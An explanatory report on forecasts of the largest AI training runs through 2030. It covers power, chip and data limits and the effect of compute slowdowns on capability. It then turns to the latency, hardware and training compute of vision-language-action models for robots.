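The largest possible training run depends on electricity and training data as well as chips. Forecasters usually estimate how much of each input will exist in the target year and what share one developer could use for a single run, then convert the usable amount into FLOP. The input that allows the fewest FLOP sets the limit.

In August 2024 Epoch AI applied this method in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and six more years at that rate would take the largest run from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI asked whether the inputs for a run that large would be available. In the table, an H100 equivalent is enough hardware to match the computing speed of one H100.

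| Input | Amount available to one run by 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency, the delay that builds up because training steps must follow one another, is a distant limit. The other three need more explanation.

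### Converting power, chips and data into FLOP

US data centers had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI assumed that the largest company would control a third of the AI capacity and could devote 80% of its share, about 8 GW, to one training run.

To convert gigawatts into FLOP, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster drawing 27 megawatts. It expected a run in 2030 to get 24 times as many FLOP from each megawatt, because chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double their speed, and runs would last three times as long. The result is

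4 × 10²⁵ × (8,000 ÷ 27) × 24 ≈ 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The last two gains are doubtful. 8-bit arithmetic sped up SK Telecom's training by only about 10%, and a run three times as long as Llama's would take 216 days. Without these two gains, 8 GW is enough for only about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI assumed that chip output would grow by 30–100% a year, in line with packaging and HBM, and that chips would get 44% faster each year. In its central estimate, one developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, that run would take about 130 days.

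The data estimate begins with 500 trillion tokens of text on the public web. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, which would take 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Images and video could add about as much data again. Epoch AI estimated that there are roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, and treated each image or second of video as equivalent to 22 tokens of text. Doubling the data quadruples the compute, because the model grows too. The figure of 22 is a guess from a range of 2 to 290, which helps explain why the range of the data estimate is so wide.

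Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Power would most likely be the first limit, followed by chips. An estimate that accounts for every input should be lower than the central estimate for any single one. For example, if power and chips each had an independent 50% chance of being sufficient for a run, the chance that both were sufficient would be only 25%. Epoch AI's simulation treats the two as partly dependent, because a boom in investment that paid for more chips would probably also pay for more power.

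### How the assumptions held up

| | Assumption in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 60% growth a year, or about 87,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 expected |
| HBM | Growth similar to packaging | Scarcer than packaging since 2025 |
| Advanced wafers | 2.2 million a year, growing 5–20% a year | 3.2–3.5 million for chips sold in 2025 |
| Computing power of newly sold chips | 1.9- to 2.9-fold growth a year | About 2.5-fold |
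| Largest campus | 1–5 GW by 2030 | About 1.1 GW |

Packaging capacity has grown slightly faster than projected. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, an industry newsletter, cites TrendForce's estimate that the gap between packaging supply and demand will shrink from 20% to 10% during 2026.

Epoch AI used one growth rate for both inputs, an assumption that failed for HBM because newer chips carry more memory relative to their speed. A B300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 and about 2.3 times its 16-bit speed, so it uses over 50% more HBM per unit of speed. So far this has changed which component is scarcest but has not pushed the growth of computing power below the projected range.

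Wafer supply seems to have grown much faster than assumed. Some of the difference may come from the method, because Epoch AI derived the newer figure from TSMC's revenue and wafer prices. Either way, the evidence supports the 2024 judgement that wafers would not be the main limit in the near term.

The total number of chips is also ahead of the projection. The world had the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips as of January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 20 million H100 equivalents. If one developer gets a fifth of the world's supply, the total must reach 100 million. Reaching that by the start of 2030 requires growth of only 1.6-fold a year, while installed computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Growth could therefore slow considerably and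 still leave enough chips.

Power is harder to check because the amount of computing a gigawatt can supply varies widely with the chips used. Epoch AI lists a site at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with 1.1 GW for about 700,000 H100 equivalents. At 1.6 kilowatts each, this is only slightly better than the 1.7 kilowatts assumed for an H100 in 2024. A B300 needs only about 0.9 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, which fits the expected improvement.

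### What the 2025 projection changed

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, projects that the largest training run of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP. This is half the earlier figure because it extrapolates the growth of training compute, whereas the earlier figure was an estimate of what the inputs would allow. Epoch AI had not found a tighter bottleneck.

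Investment became the main uncertainty. The hardware for such a run would cost about $200 billion, and investors will pay for it only if they expect AI to earn enough. Epoch AI considers this investment plausible because leading developers' revenue had been tripling each year.

The 2025 report also relies more on synthetic data, meaning text that models generate. It says that developers could use up public human-written text before 2027, but that reasoning training needs little human-written text. In training DeepSeek's R1 model, tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems yielded trillions of generated tokens. The 2024 estimate had left out synthetic data, partly because generating it might take as much compute as training on it. Using synthetic data would remove the fixed limit on data, but each run could need up to twice as much compute.

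Epoch AI also dropped its earlier assumption that training runs would keep getting longer, citing reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. But it also finds, from its own data on individual models, that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If the two-month figure is right, developers need more chips and power to reach the same total compute than they would with longer runs.

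In the projection, the largest training runs grow 4- to 5-fold a year while installed computing capacity grows only 2.3-fold. Both rates cannot continue indefinitely, but runs can outgrow capacity for now because a single run uses only about 2.5% of it. That share would roughly double each year and reach 26% in about three and a half years, in early 2029. This was Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 for the share one run could use. If it is the maximum, runs could then grow only as fast as the total supply of chips.

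### From compute to capability

The size of a training run is only a rough guide to what the resulting model will be able to do. Models trained with more compute generally perform better, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, training compute explains less than half of the variation in scores between models. Compute is even less useful for predicting performance on tasks where no model has made progress yet, and Epoch AI does not claim to predict when AI will match people at every kind of mental work.

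Better algorithms weaken the link further, because they reduce the compute needed for a given result. Forecasters often multiply a run's FLOP by an efficiency factor and call the product effective compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that this factor grows about 3.5-fold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. At 3.5-fold a year, matching today's result two years from now would take about a twelfth of the compute.

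If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, effective compute would still grow at a bit less than half its usual exponential rate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged in an older study that efficiency gains were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in computing. Those gains may themselves slow, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

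Developers can also shift compute between training and inference. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained with ten times less compute can match a better-trained one by using about ten times as much compute per answer. A company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving users could therefore use 10 for each and provide answers of the same quality with 20 units instead of 101. A company that cannot enlarge its training runs can still improve its answers by letting its models reason for longer, though this takes more compute per request, so the size of the largest training run is an incomplete measure of progress.

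### How much a slowdown would delay progress

Whitfill and colleagues tried to calculate the delay. They measure capability by the time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses: the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their model has three main assumptions:

- The time horizon is a power law of effective compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies the horizon by the same factor.
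- Algorithms improve only through experiments that use computing power.
- Training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute.

The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at steady exponential rates for years. Under these assumptions, that gives

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth).

Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The paper tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, because each family comes in several sizes trained with the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families. On a similar slope, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

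The paper estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, models reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. For example, if the growth rate halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 comes a year late and one due in 2031 comes three years late.

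Allowing for diminishing returns lengthens the delays, with a one-week horizon coming seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still lowers horizon growth by about 45%.

Later measurements cast doubt on the paper's dates. Its baseline is a horizon that doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as OpenAI's research compute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which is about 17-fold a year. Compute has not accelerated to match, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on it is growing threefold a year. Something other than the amount of compute must have contributed, perhaps the spread of reasoning training, so the paper's dates are probably too late. The finding that a slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones doesn't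 depend on the baseline.

The second assumption also rules out the possibility that AI systems doing AI research could improve algorithms fast enough to make up for a shortage of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance that limited computing power would not prevent this, though it presents the argument as a rough research note. If it is right, the delays in the model apply only until AI takes over much of the research.

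### The case that hardware will slow progress before 2030

The best argument for a slowdown is about time more than physical supply. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using its results. Renting GPUs takes almost no time, and buying them takes about half a year. Building a large data center takes one to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much bigger one, so longer projects also delay the next round.

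OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. The 2035 date assumes that the waits accumulate. Going from $15 billion to a trillion is 1.8 tenfold steps, so waiting only once for the longer lead time would move the date to about 2032. Epoch AI also says that lead times could plausibly increase by as little as four months per tenfold step.

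Money may already be getting tighter. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow the difference, but lenders may be less willing than the companies to wait for returns.

Text could also run short sooner than Epoch AI's rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that sparse mixture-of-experts models may train best on about 240 tokens per active parameter. Five hundred trillion tokens would then support a run of only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a twelfth of the earlier figure. The example model was trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter, although developers also train small models for longer to make them cheaper to serve. The post also says that developers can probably repeat text up to about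 five times with little harm, which would raise the limit 25-fold, to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### The case that it will not

Construction has not slowed much. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year, to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowdown since 2024 in the growth of computing power from newly sold chips.

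The leading developers can also get more computing power by taking a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Even the lead-time article says training compute could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if developers put more of their chips into training.

Lead times can shrink when a company is willing to pay. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, instead of the typical one to two years. Developers who cannot get power from the grid can use gas or solar plants, which take less than two years to build. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas plants would add at most about 20% to the cost of H100s, rising to 40% of the cost of chips by 2030 because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more efficient. New transmission lines are a more serious obstacle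 because they take about ten years to build.

The two cases are partly compatible, because training compute could slow down noticeably and still reach Epoch AI's 2025 projection of 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Getting there from Grok 4 in mid-2025 takes growth of 2.6-fold a year, far below the historical 4- to 5-fold. Until about 2028, the largest runs will mostly use chips and buildings that companies have already ordered, so a slowdown is more likely after that. It probably depends more on whether AI revenue keeps growing than on any one component.

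### Common errors in these forecasts

Extending a growth rate can give accurate forecasts for years and then an impossible one. TSMC's packaging capacity grew by about 87% in 2025, to roughly 70,000 wafers a month. Five more years at that rate would bring it to 1.6 million a month, which would take 19 plants the size of TSMC's Advanced Backend Fab 6, each processing up to 83,000 a month. For the next two or three years, adding up the factories under construction is safer. Beyond that, forecasters should state how many new factories the growth rate requires.

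A rise in memory prices also does not put a hard limit on the size of training runs. At the 2025 estimate of $15 per gigabyte, an H200 contains about $2,100 of HBM. TrendForce's forecast increase of 121% would add about $2,600, less than 9% of the roughly $30,000 that an H100 cost in 2024. A developer planning a major run would pay that. The higher price mainly affects who gets the scarce chips, and smaller buyers are more likely to go without. By contrast, no buyer can get power through an unfinished transmission line at any price.

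Forecasters can easily count the same chips twice when one company owns them and another uses them. Five large cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30%. These shares overlap because the developers rent many of their chips from the cloud companies. Similarly, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 site, but Anthropic uses it. A forecast should count chips either by owner or by user, then subtract those used to serve customers before assigning the rest to training.

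A forecast can count chip improvements twice in the same way. Epoch AI's figure of 100 million H100 equivalents for 2030 already includes faster future chips, so multiplying it by another six years of 44% annual gains would overstate the largest possible run by a factor of almost nine.

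## Running a model inside a robot

A robot's onboard computer runs on a battery and is much slower than a data center's chips. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable in a chatbot, but a robot's surroundings change while it calculates, so it may miss the cup it was reaching for. Much of the research on general-purpose robots now uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Although most of the openly available ones have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the example model's 1 trillion, many are still too slow.

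### Command rates and delays

A robot's motors need a steady stream of commands. The command rate is separate from the delay between seeing something and reacting to it. A model that takes 300 milliseconds to run can still supply 50 commands a second if it produces 15 at a time, but the robot will react late even though it moves smoothly.

| Task | Commands per second | Delay it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
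| Keeping balance on two legs | Several hundred to 1,000 | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds |
| Moving arms and hands | 20–200 | Tens of milliseconds for moving objects, about 300 for objects at rest |
| Planning the next step of a task | 1–10 | A tenth of a second to several seconds |

The values for balance are typical of legged robots, and most of the delays are rough estimates. The rates for arms and hands come from actual systems. LIBERO, a simulator for testing robot models, executes 20 commands a second. Physical Intelligence's π0 model has a target of 50 (Black, Galliker and Levine, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, 2025), and humanoid robots from the company Figure use 200.

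Balancing leaves a robot the least time to react. If its centre of mass is a metre above the ground and it starts to tip, its lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds. A small separate controller therefore usually keeps the robot upright. Sacra's *figure ai*, an investor profile, describes such a controller in Figure's robots, trained on human motion data and in simulation. In grasping, the time available depends on how fast the object is moving. A folded shirt stays still, but an object moving at half a metre per second travels 15 cm in 300 milliseconds.

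### Onboard computers

Nvidia's Jetson Thor is one of the most powerful computers made for robots. According to Verdict's *Nvidia announces Jetson T3000 and T2000 edge AI modules*, robot makers including Boston Dynamics and 1X have adopted it. The figures for the T5000, Thor's largest module, and for AMD's rival chip come from Xu, Tan and colleagues' *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot models on onboard hardware.

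| Computer | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson T5000 (Thor) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W |
| Nvidia Jetson T3000 (expected early 2027) | 32 GB | 273 GB/s | About half the T5000's |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 45–120 W |
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | Up to 700 W |

Macnica, a distributor, also lists a T4000 with 64 GB of memory and the same bandwidth as the T5000. At 130 W, a Thor alone would drain a 1-kilowatt-hour battery in less than eight hours.

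Thor's arithmetic is fast relative to its memory bandwidth. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives 2,070 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits, twice the 1,035 trillion that Xu and colleagues list. The higher figure probably assumes that half the parameters are zero. At 16 bits, Thor reaches 258 trillion FLOP/s, so its break-even point is 945 operations per byte, three times the H100's. A robot's computer serves only one robot, so it can't get closer to that point by batching many users' requests.

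The T3000 has the same bandwidth as the T5000 but well under half its advertised 4-bit speed. NVIDIA claims the two run vision-language-action models about equally fast, as expected if bandwidth limits their speed. The company also presents the T3000's smaller memory as a way to save money while memory prices are high.

### What the bandwidth allows

For a model that writes its output one token at a time, memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed:

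passes per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 7 GB at 8 bits. Thor can read 273 GB from memory per second and must read the whole model on each pass, so it can make at most 273 ÷ 7 = 39 passes per second. OpenVLA, an open model of about this size, produces one token per pass and uses seven tokens for each action: three for the hand's change in position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. That allows 5 to 6 actions per second, compared with the 20 per second used in LIBERO.

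Real systems run slower than their memory bandwidth allows. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) timed OpenVLA on an RTX A5000, a workstation GPU with a bandwidth of 768 GB/s. The first of the seven passes, which also processes the camera image, took 102 milliseconds, and the other six took 29 each. Reading the 15 GB of 16-bit parameters at full bandwidth would take 20 milliseconds per pass. If Thor fell short of its bandwidth limit by the same proportion, it would manage fewer than four actions per second.

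The example model is much too large for a robot. At 4 bits, Thor could read the model's 16 GB of active parameters 17 times a second, but all 500 GB of parameters would have to be in memory. Five Thors could hold them and would draw up to 650 W. Even then, the hundreds of tokens in a camera image would together use almost every expert, so processing each new image would require reading nearly all 500 GB, which would take 1.8 seconds at a single Thor's bandwidth.

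*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often Thor could run π0 and larger versions of it at 16 bits. The original, with 2.7 billion parameters by the paper's count, could run 19 times a second. A version with 9.1 billion could run 3.9 times a second, and one with 16.7 billion could run 2.1 times. Keeping earlier camera images in the KV cache also slows the model. With three images from each of 100 earlier moments, the original would run 8.1 times a second, and with 1,000 moments it would run 1.3 times.

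### Predicting a block of movements

Many newer models predict a block of movements, known as an action chunk, in one call. π0 predicts 50 movements per chunk, enough for one second. Its main part processes images and language once per chunk. A smaller part with 0.3 billion parameters, the action expert, then generates the movements using flow matching. It starts with random numbers for all 50 movements and refines them together in 10 steps, reading its parameters once per step.

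Writing the same block token by token would take far longer. A robot with two arms needs 14 numbers per movement, so the block would take 700 passes through the larger part of the model. Jiang and colleagues put the time on a B100, a data-center GPU, at 328 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for flow matching. Making the block five times longer would add only 11% to the flow-matching time, because the action expert spends most of its time reading parameters. Using 50 refinement steps instead of 10 would more than double the flow-matching time.

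Planning movements in blocks raises the command rate, but it makes the robot slower to react to changes. Robots often carry out about half of a block before switching to the next. For π0, that is 25 movements, or half a second. If the model takes 100 milliseconds to run, the robot makes the last of those movements using an image that is 0.6 seconds old.

Switching between blocks is also difficult. A robot that stops to wait for each new block moves haltingly. If the model calculates the next block while the robot is moving, the new block may not follow smoothly from the old one. For example, the old block may take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it, so switching halfway would jerk the arm.

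Black and colleagues introduced real-time chunking to solve this problem. The software estimates how many movements from the old block the robot will make before the new block is ready, and keeps those fixed. The model fills in the rest, staying close to the old plan at first and departing from it more freely later. In tests with π0.5, π0's successor, a two-armed robot made the same motion 20% faster than with pauses, and could light a match despite delays of over 300 milliseconds.

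The method works only if the delay is at most half a block, or half a second for π0. This is because the robot carries out at least one delay's worth of movements between the start of one calculation and the next, and the old block must still hold enough movements to cover the next delay. The method also adds arithmetic to every refinement step. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) avoids this by training the model to continue from fixed movements. Even with smoother transitions, the model still plans each block from an image taken before the block begins, as *FutureRTC* (2026) points out.

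### Measured latency by stage

Xu and colleagues timed 18 open models on a Thor, using the developers' own software with optional speed-ups turned off. The table shows five of them, with times in milliseconds. The last column is the time for a call divided by the number of movements in the block.

| Model | Parameters | Preparing inputs | Vision | Prefill | Generating movements | Total | Per movement |
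|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | 14 | 20 | 19 | 68 | 123 | 7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 billion | 49 | 44 | 155 | 2 | 254 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | 3 | 163 | 69 | 168 | 403 | 8 |
| pi0-FAST | 3.5 billion | 6 | 168 | 66 | 774 | 1,016 | 99 |
| MolmoAct2-Think | 5.5 billion | 21 | 33 | 95 | 4,436 | 4,635 | 446 |

The LIBERO benchmark runs at 20 commands a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds per movement. Only 10 of the 19 configurations met that limit (one model counts twice because it has two ways of generating movements). Model size explained just 9% of the variation in latency, but the method of generating movements mattered far more. OpenVLA-OFT predicts a whole block of movements in one pass, while pi0-FAST generates tokens one after another and MolmoAct2-Think generates intermediate reasoning first.

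The slowest model, VLA-0, took 6.3 seconds to generate the 208 tokens for one block of movements. Each token took about 30 milliseconds, close to the 27 milliseconds needed to read all 7.5 GB of parameters from memory. In VLA-0's standard test, the robot uses only the first movement of each block, so on a Thor it would move about once every six seconds.

Generating movements was the longest stage in 14 of the 19 configurations. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) found the same on an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, where this stage took 65–75% of the time in three models.

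### Memory bandwidth or computing?

Unoptimized software accounted for much of π0.5's delay in the table. On a slightly smaller task, with 10 movements per block, the model took 318 milliseconds with optional speed-ups turned off. The released version, which uses compilation, took 128 milliseconds. Compilation prepares the whole calculation in advance instead of launching it piece by piece. Xu and colleagues cut the time to 73 milliseconds with specialised software that combines many small operations, mostly at 16 bits. Storing the parameters at 4 and 8 bits reduced it to 44 milliseconds.

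In that fastest version, each refinement step took 1.9 milliseconds. Reading the parameters takes at least 1.2 milliseconds and the arithmetic only about 0.02, so memory bandwidth was the main limit. Prefill took 15 milliseconds, but reading the parameters takes at least 4.2 and the arithmetic at least 2.5, so better software could still shorten it. In GR00T N1.7, preparing the inputs on the CPU was the longest remaining stage. It took 39% of the time, and a faster GPU would not shorten it.

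Computing speed was not the main limit for any GPU stage of these two models on Thor. AMD's chip has similar memory bandwidth but less than a quarter of Thor's 16-bit computing speed. On that chip, computing speed did limit vision and the prefill of π0.5, though inefficient software kept both well below the chip's peak.

*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) shows how bandwidth affects the speed of a single model. By the paper's figures, the RTX 5090, a desktop GPU, has 6.6 times Thor's memory bandwidth but slightly less 16-bit speed. The model's calculated minimum running time was 108 milliseconds on the RTX 5090, where arithmetic was the limit, and 340 milliseconds on Thor, where memory bandwidth was the limit. These estimates are optimistic, since the measured time on the RTX 5090 was 225 milliseconds.

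Thor's spare arithmetic capacity can still be useful. In *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026), π0.5 took 127 milliseconds to generate one block on Thor and 150 milliseconds to generate five, so software could choose among several candidate blocks with little extra delay. On Jetson Orin, Thor's predecessor, one block took 310 milliseconds.

### Shorter number formats and smaller models

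Quantization speeds up every stage that memory bandwidth limits, but it may change the robot's movements. Xu and colleagues compared π0.5's outputs before and after quantization on 11 camera frames, using a similarity score in which 1 means that two outputs have the same direction and proportions. At 8 bits, the score never fell below 0.998. At 4 bits, the typical score was also 0.998, but the lowest was 0.93.

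It is uncertain how much that affects whether a robot completes a task, because the comparison covered only single outputs. Ordinary software optimization can cause larger changes. Two runs of the same optimized π0.5 sometimes differed on whether to open or close the gripper. The 4-bit software was also available for only two of the 18 models, and only on Nvidia's hardware.

Developers can also remove less important parts of a model. *SPAR* (2026) did this with π0.5 on a Jetson AGX Orin, cutting latency from 295 to 149 milliseconds and memory use by 63%. Thor still performs better running the full model with good software.

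### Pairing a slow model with a fast one

Figure's *Helix* runs two models on separate onboard GPUs. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a list of numbers describing the goal to the smaller model, which has 80 million parameters and sends commands to the arms, hands, torso and head 200 times a second. The smaller model also receives the camera images, so it can adjust a grip without waiting for the larger one.

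At 8 bits per parameter, reading the large model nine times a second takes 63 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and reading the small one 200 times a second takes 16 GB/s. Running the large model 200 times a second would take 1,400 GB/s, five times Thor's bandwidth.

The small, fast model has to handle anything unexpected between updates. If each update takes the whole interval to calculate, the small model's goal can be about a quarter of a second out of date. Figure trains with a matching delay so that the small model learns to work with old goals. The company says the robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar objects, but its announcement gives no success rate. Black and colleagues note that this design limits the size of the fast model and needs its own training method.

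The split helps more when the fast part is smaller. Jiang and colleagues estimate that splitting π0 this way on Thor would raise its rate only from 19 to 28 runs per second. The fast part would still have to process images and refine each block in 10 steps, which takes 32 milliseconds.

A drone can use a single model to steer quickly and to describe the scene more slowly. The model in *LiteVLA-H* (2026), running on a Jetson AGX Orin, returns a steering command in 51 milliseconds and a scene description in 150 to 165. Prefill, the processing of the input before the model generates any output, takes 48 of the 51 milliseconds, so shortening the command would hardly reduce the delay.

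### Sending the work to a data center

A robot can also send its camera images to a server and receive movement commands back. The table gives Jiang and colleagues' estimates for π0 on a B100. In the last column, the robot sends new images before the previous answer arrives.

| Connection | Delay | Blocks per second, one at a time | Blocks per second, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Thor on the robot) | 53 ms | 19 | – |
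| WiFi 7 to a nearby server | 8 ms | 120 | 314 |
| 5G to a nearby server | 28 ms | 36 | 215 |
| 4G to a nearby server | 73 ms | 14 | 50 |
| Wired link to a nearby data center | 23 ms | 43 | 314 |
| 4G to a distant data center | 273 ms | 4 | 50 |

With a good connection, the server returns a result sooner than the robot's own computer could. Overlapping the requests raises the number of blocks per second, but every block sent over the slowest connection still arrives 273 milliseconds late.

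The network estimates are optimistic. The 4G and 5G rates imply that the robot uploads only about 47 KB each time, enough for three small compressed images. With ten times as much data, the delay over 4G would rise from 73 to about 250 milliseconds. The estimates also assume constant network speeds. Black and colleagues cite a network delay of 13 milliseconds for π0 over a wired connection in perfect conditions, and expect more than 20 milliseconds in realistic ones.

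Servers have a greater advantage with larger models. A version of π0 with 81 billion parameters would not fit on Thor at 16 bits, but a B100 could run it in 104 milliseconds, or about 130 milliseconds including a 5G connection. The example model could also run in a data center as a planner. At 35 tokens per second, it would write a 100-token plan in about three seconds, which is fast enough to choose the next step in tidying a room but too slow to control a hand.

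Running π0's main part on the server and its action expert on the robot is usually slower than running the whole model in either place. The server has to send the KV cache, about 15 MB, for every block of movements, which takes 44 milliseconds over WiFi 7 and 258 over 5G. If the whole model ran on the server, it would send only the finished movements, which take up a few kilobytes. Helix's split would suit a network better, because its large model sends only one short list of numbers.

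### When the connection fails

There seem to be no published tests of how vision-language-action models perform when the connection drops. Studies of delay usually hold it constant. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), for example, used a fixed delay of 267 milliseconds in its main tests and added idle time when the model finished early. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) counts network time as part of the model's delay, which works for a slow connection but not for one that fails completely.

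A block of movements gives the robot a short reserve if it loses its connection. Suppose π0 predicts 50 movements per block, the total delay is 100 milliseconds and the robot requests a new block after every 25 movements. When a block arrives, the time for its first 5 movements has already passed, so 45 are left, or 0.9 seconds. When the next block is due, 20 are left, or 0.4 seconds. The robot can therefore continue for 0.4 to 0.9 seconds after losing its connection, but without reacting to anything new.

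The table shows which tasks should still work, based on the delays they tolerate and the size of this reserve. It assumes the named task runs on the server and everything faster runs on the robot.

| Task | Steady delay of 100–300 ms | No connection for several seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Robot falls | Robot falls |
| Catching an object or taking it from a moving person | Likely to fail | Fails |
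| Folding laundry or sorting objects at rest | Works with blocks of movements | Robot pauses, then continues |
| Pouring a drink or carrying a hot pan | Works if the robot moves slowly | Needs an onboard model to finish or stop safely |
| Planning | Works | Robot finishes the current step, then waits |

A robot arm bolted to a bench can pause safely in almost any position, but a humanoid on a staircase needs enough onboard computing to keep its balance and reach a stable position. Fixed robots in a factory can also use a cable, which removes most of the risk. For mobile robots in homes, it is safer to run balance, hand movements and obstacle avoidance on board and leave planning to the data center. Xu and colleagues mention privacy as another reason to keep the work on board, because the robot's cameras may record things its owner doesn't want to send to a server.

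## Gathering data and computing power to train robot models

Training a robot model takes far fewer accelerators than training a large language model. Finding examples to learn from is the harder part. Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but hardly anyone recorded robot movements until developers began paying for it.

### About 1% of frontier compute

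In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest manipulation models, which control robot arms and hands, typically used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models in other fields. The figure is the ratio between two trend lines on 6 August 2025. It is rough, because the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% range for the robot trend is five times the central value.

Some of the best-known robot models used much less than 1%.

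| Model | Training compute | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 6.1 × 10²² FLOP | 0.01% |
| Helix (Figure) | 8.8 × 10²² | 0.02% |
| OpenVLA | 1.1 × 10²³ | 0.02% |
| GR00T N1.5 (Nvidia) | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.12% |
| A small Cosmos video model, adapted to control a robot | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.28% |

At 40% utilization, 30 H100s could do the arithmetic for training π0.5 in 60 days, while the example model would need 1,450. Even the largest model in the table is below the trend line, partly because the line includes PaLM-SayCan, a 2022 system that used a large language model as its planner and took far more compute than other robot models of its time.

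Epoch AI counts all the compute used to train any parameters that affect the robot's actions, including earlier training on text and images. Only about 10²³ of GR00T N1.5's 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP went into robot training. The count excludes the compute used to generate training data, which can exceed the compute it includes. Nvidia's Cosmos models supplied data for GR00T N1, and the largest of them took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 20 times as much as GR00T N1. Epoch AI also left out models such as Google's Gemini Robotics because too little is public to estimate their compute.

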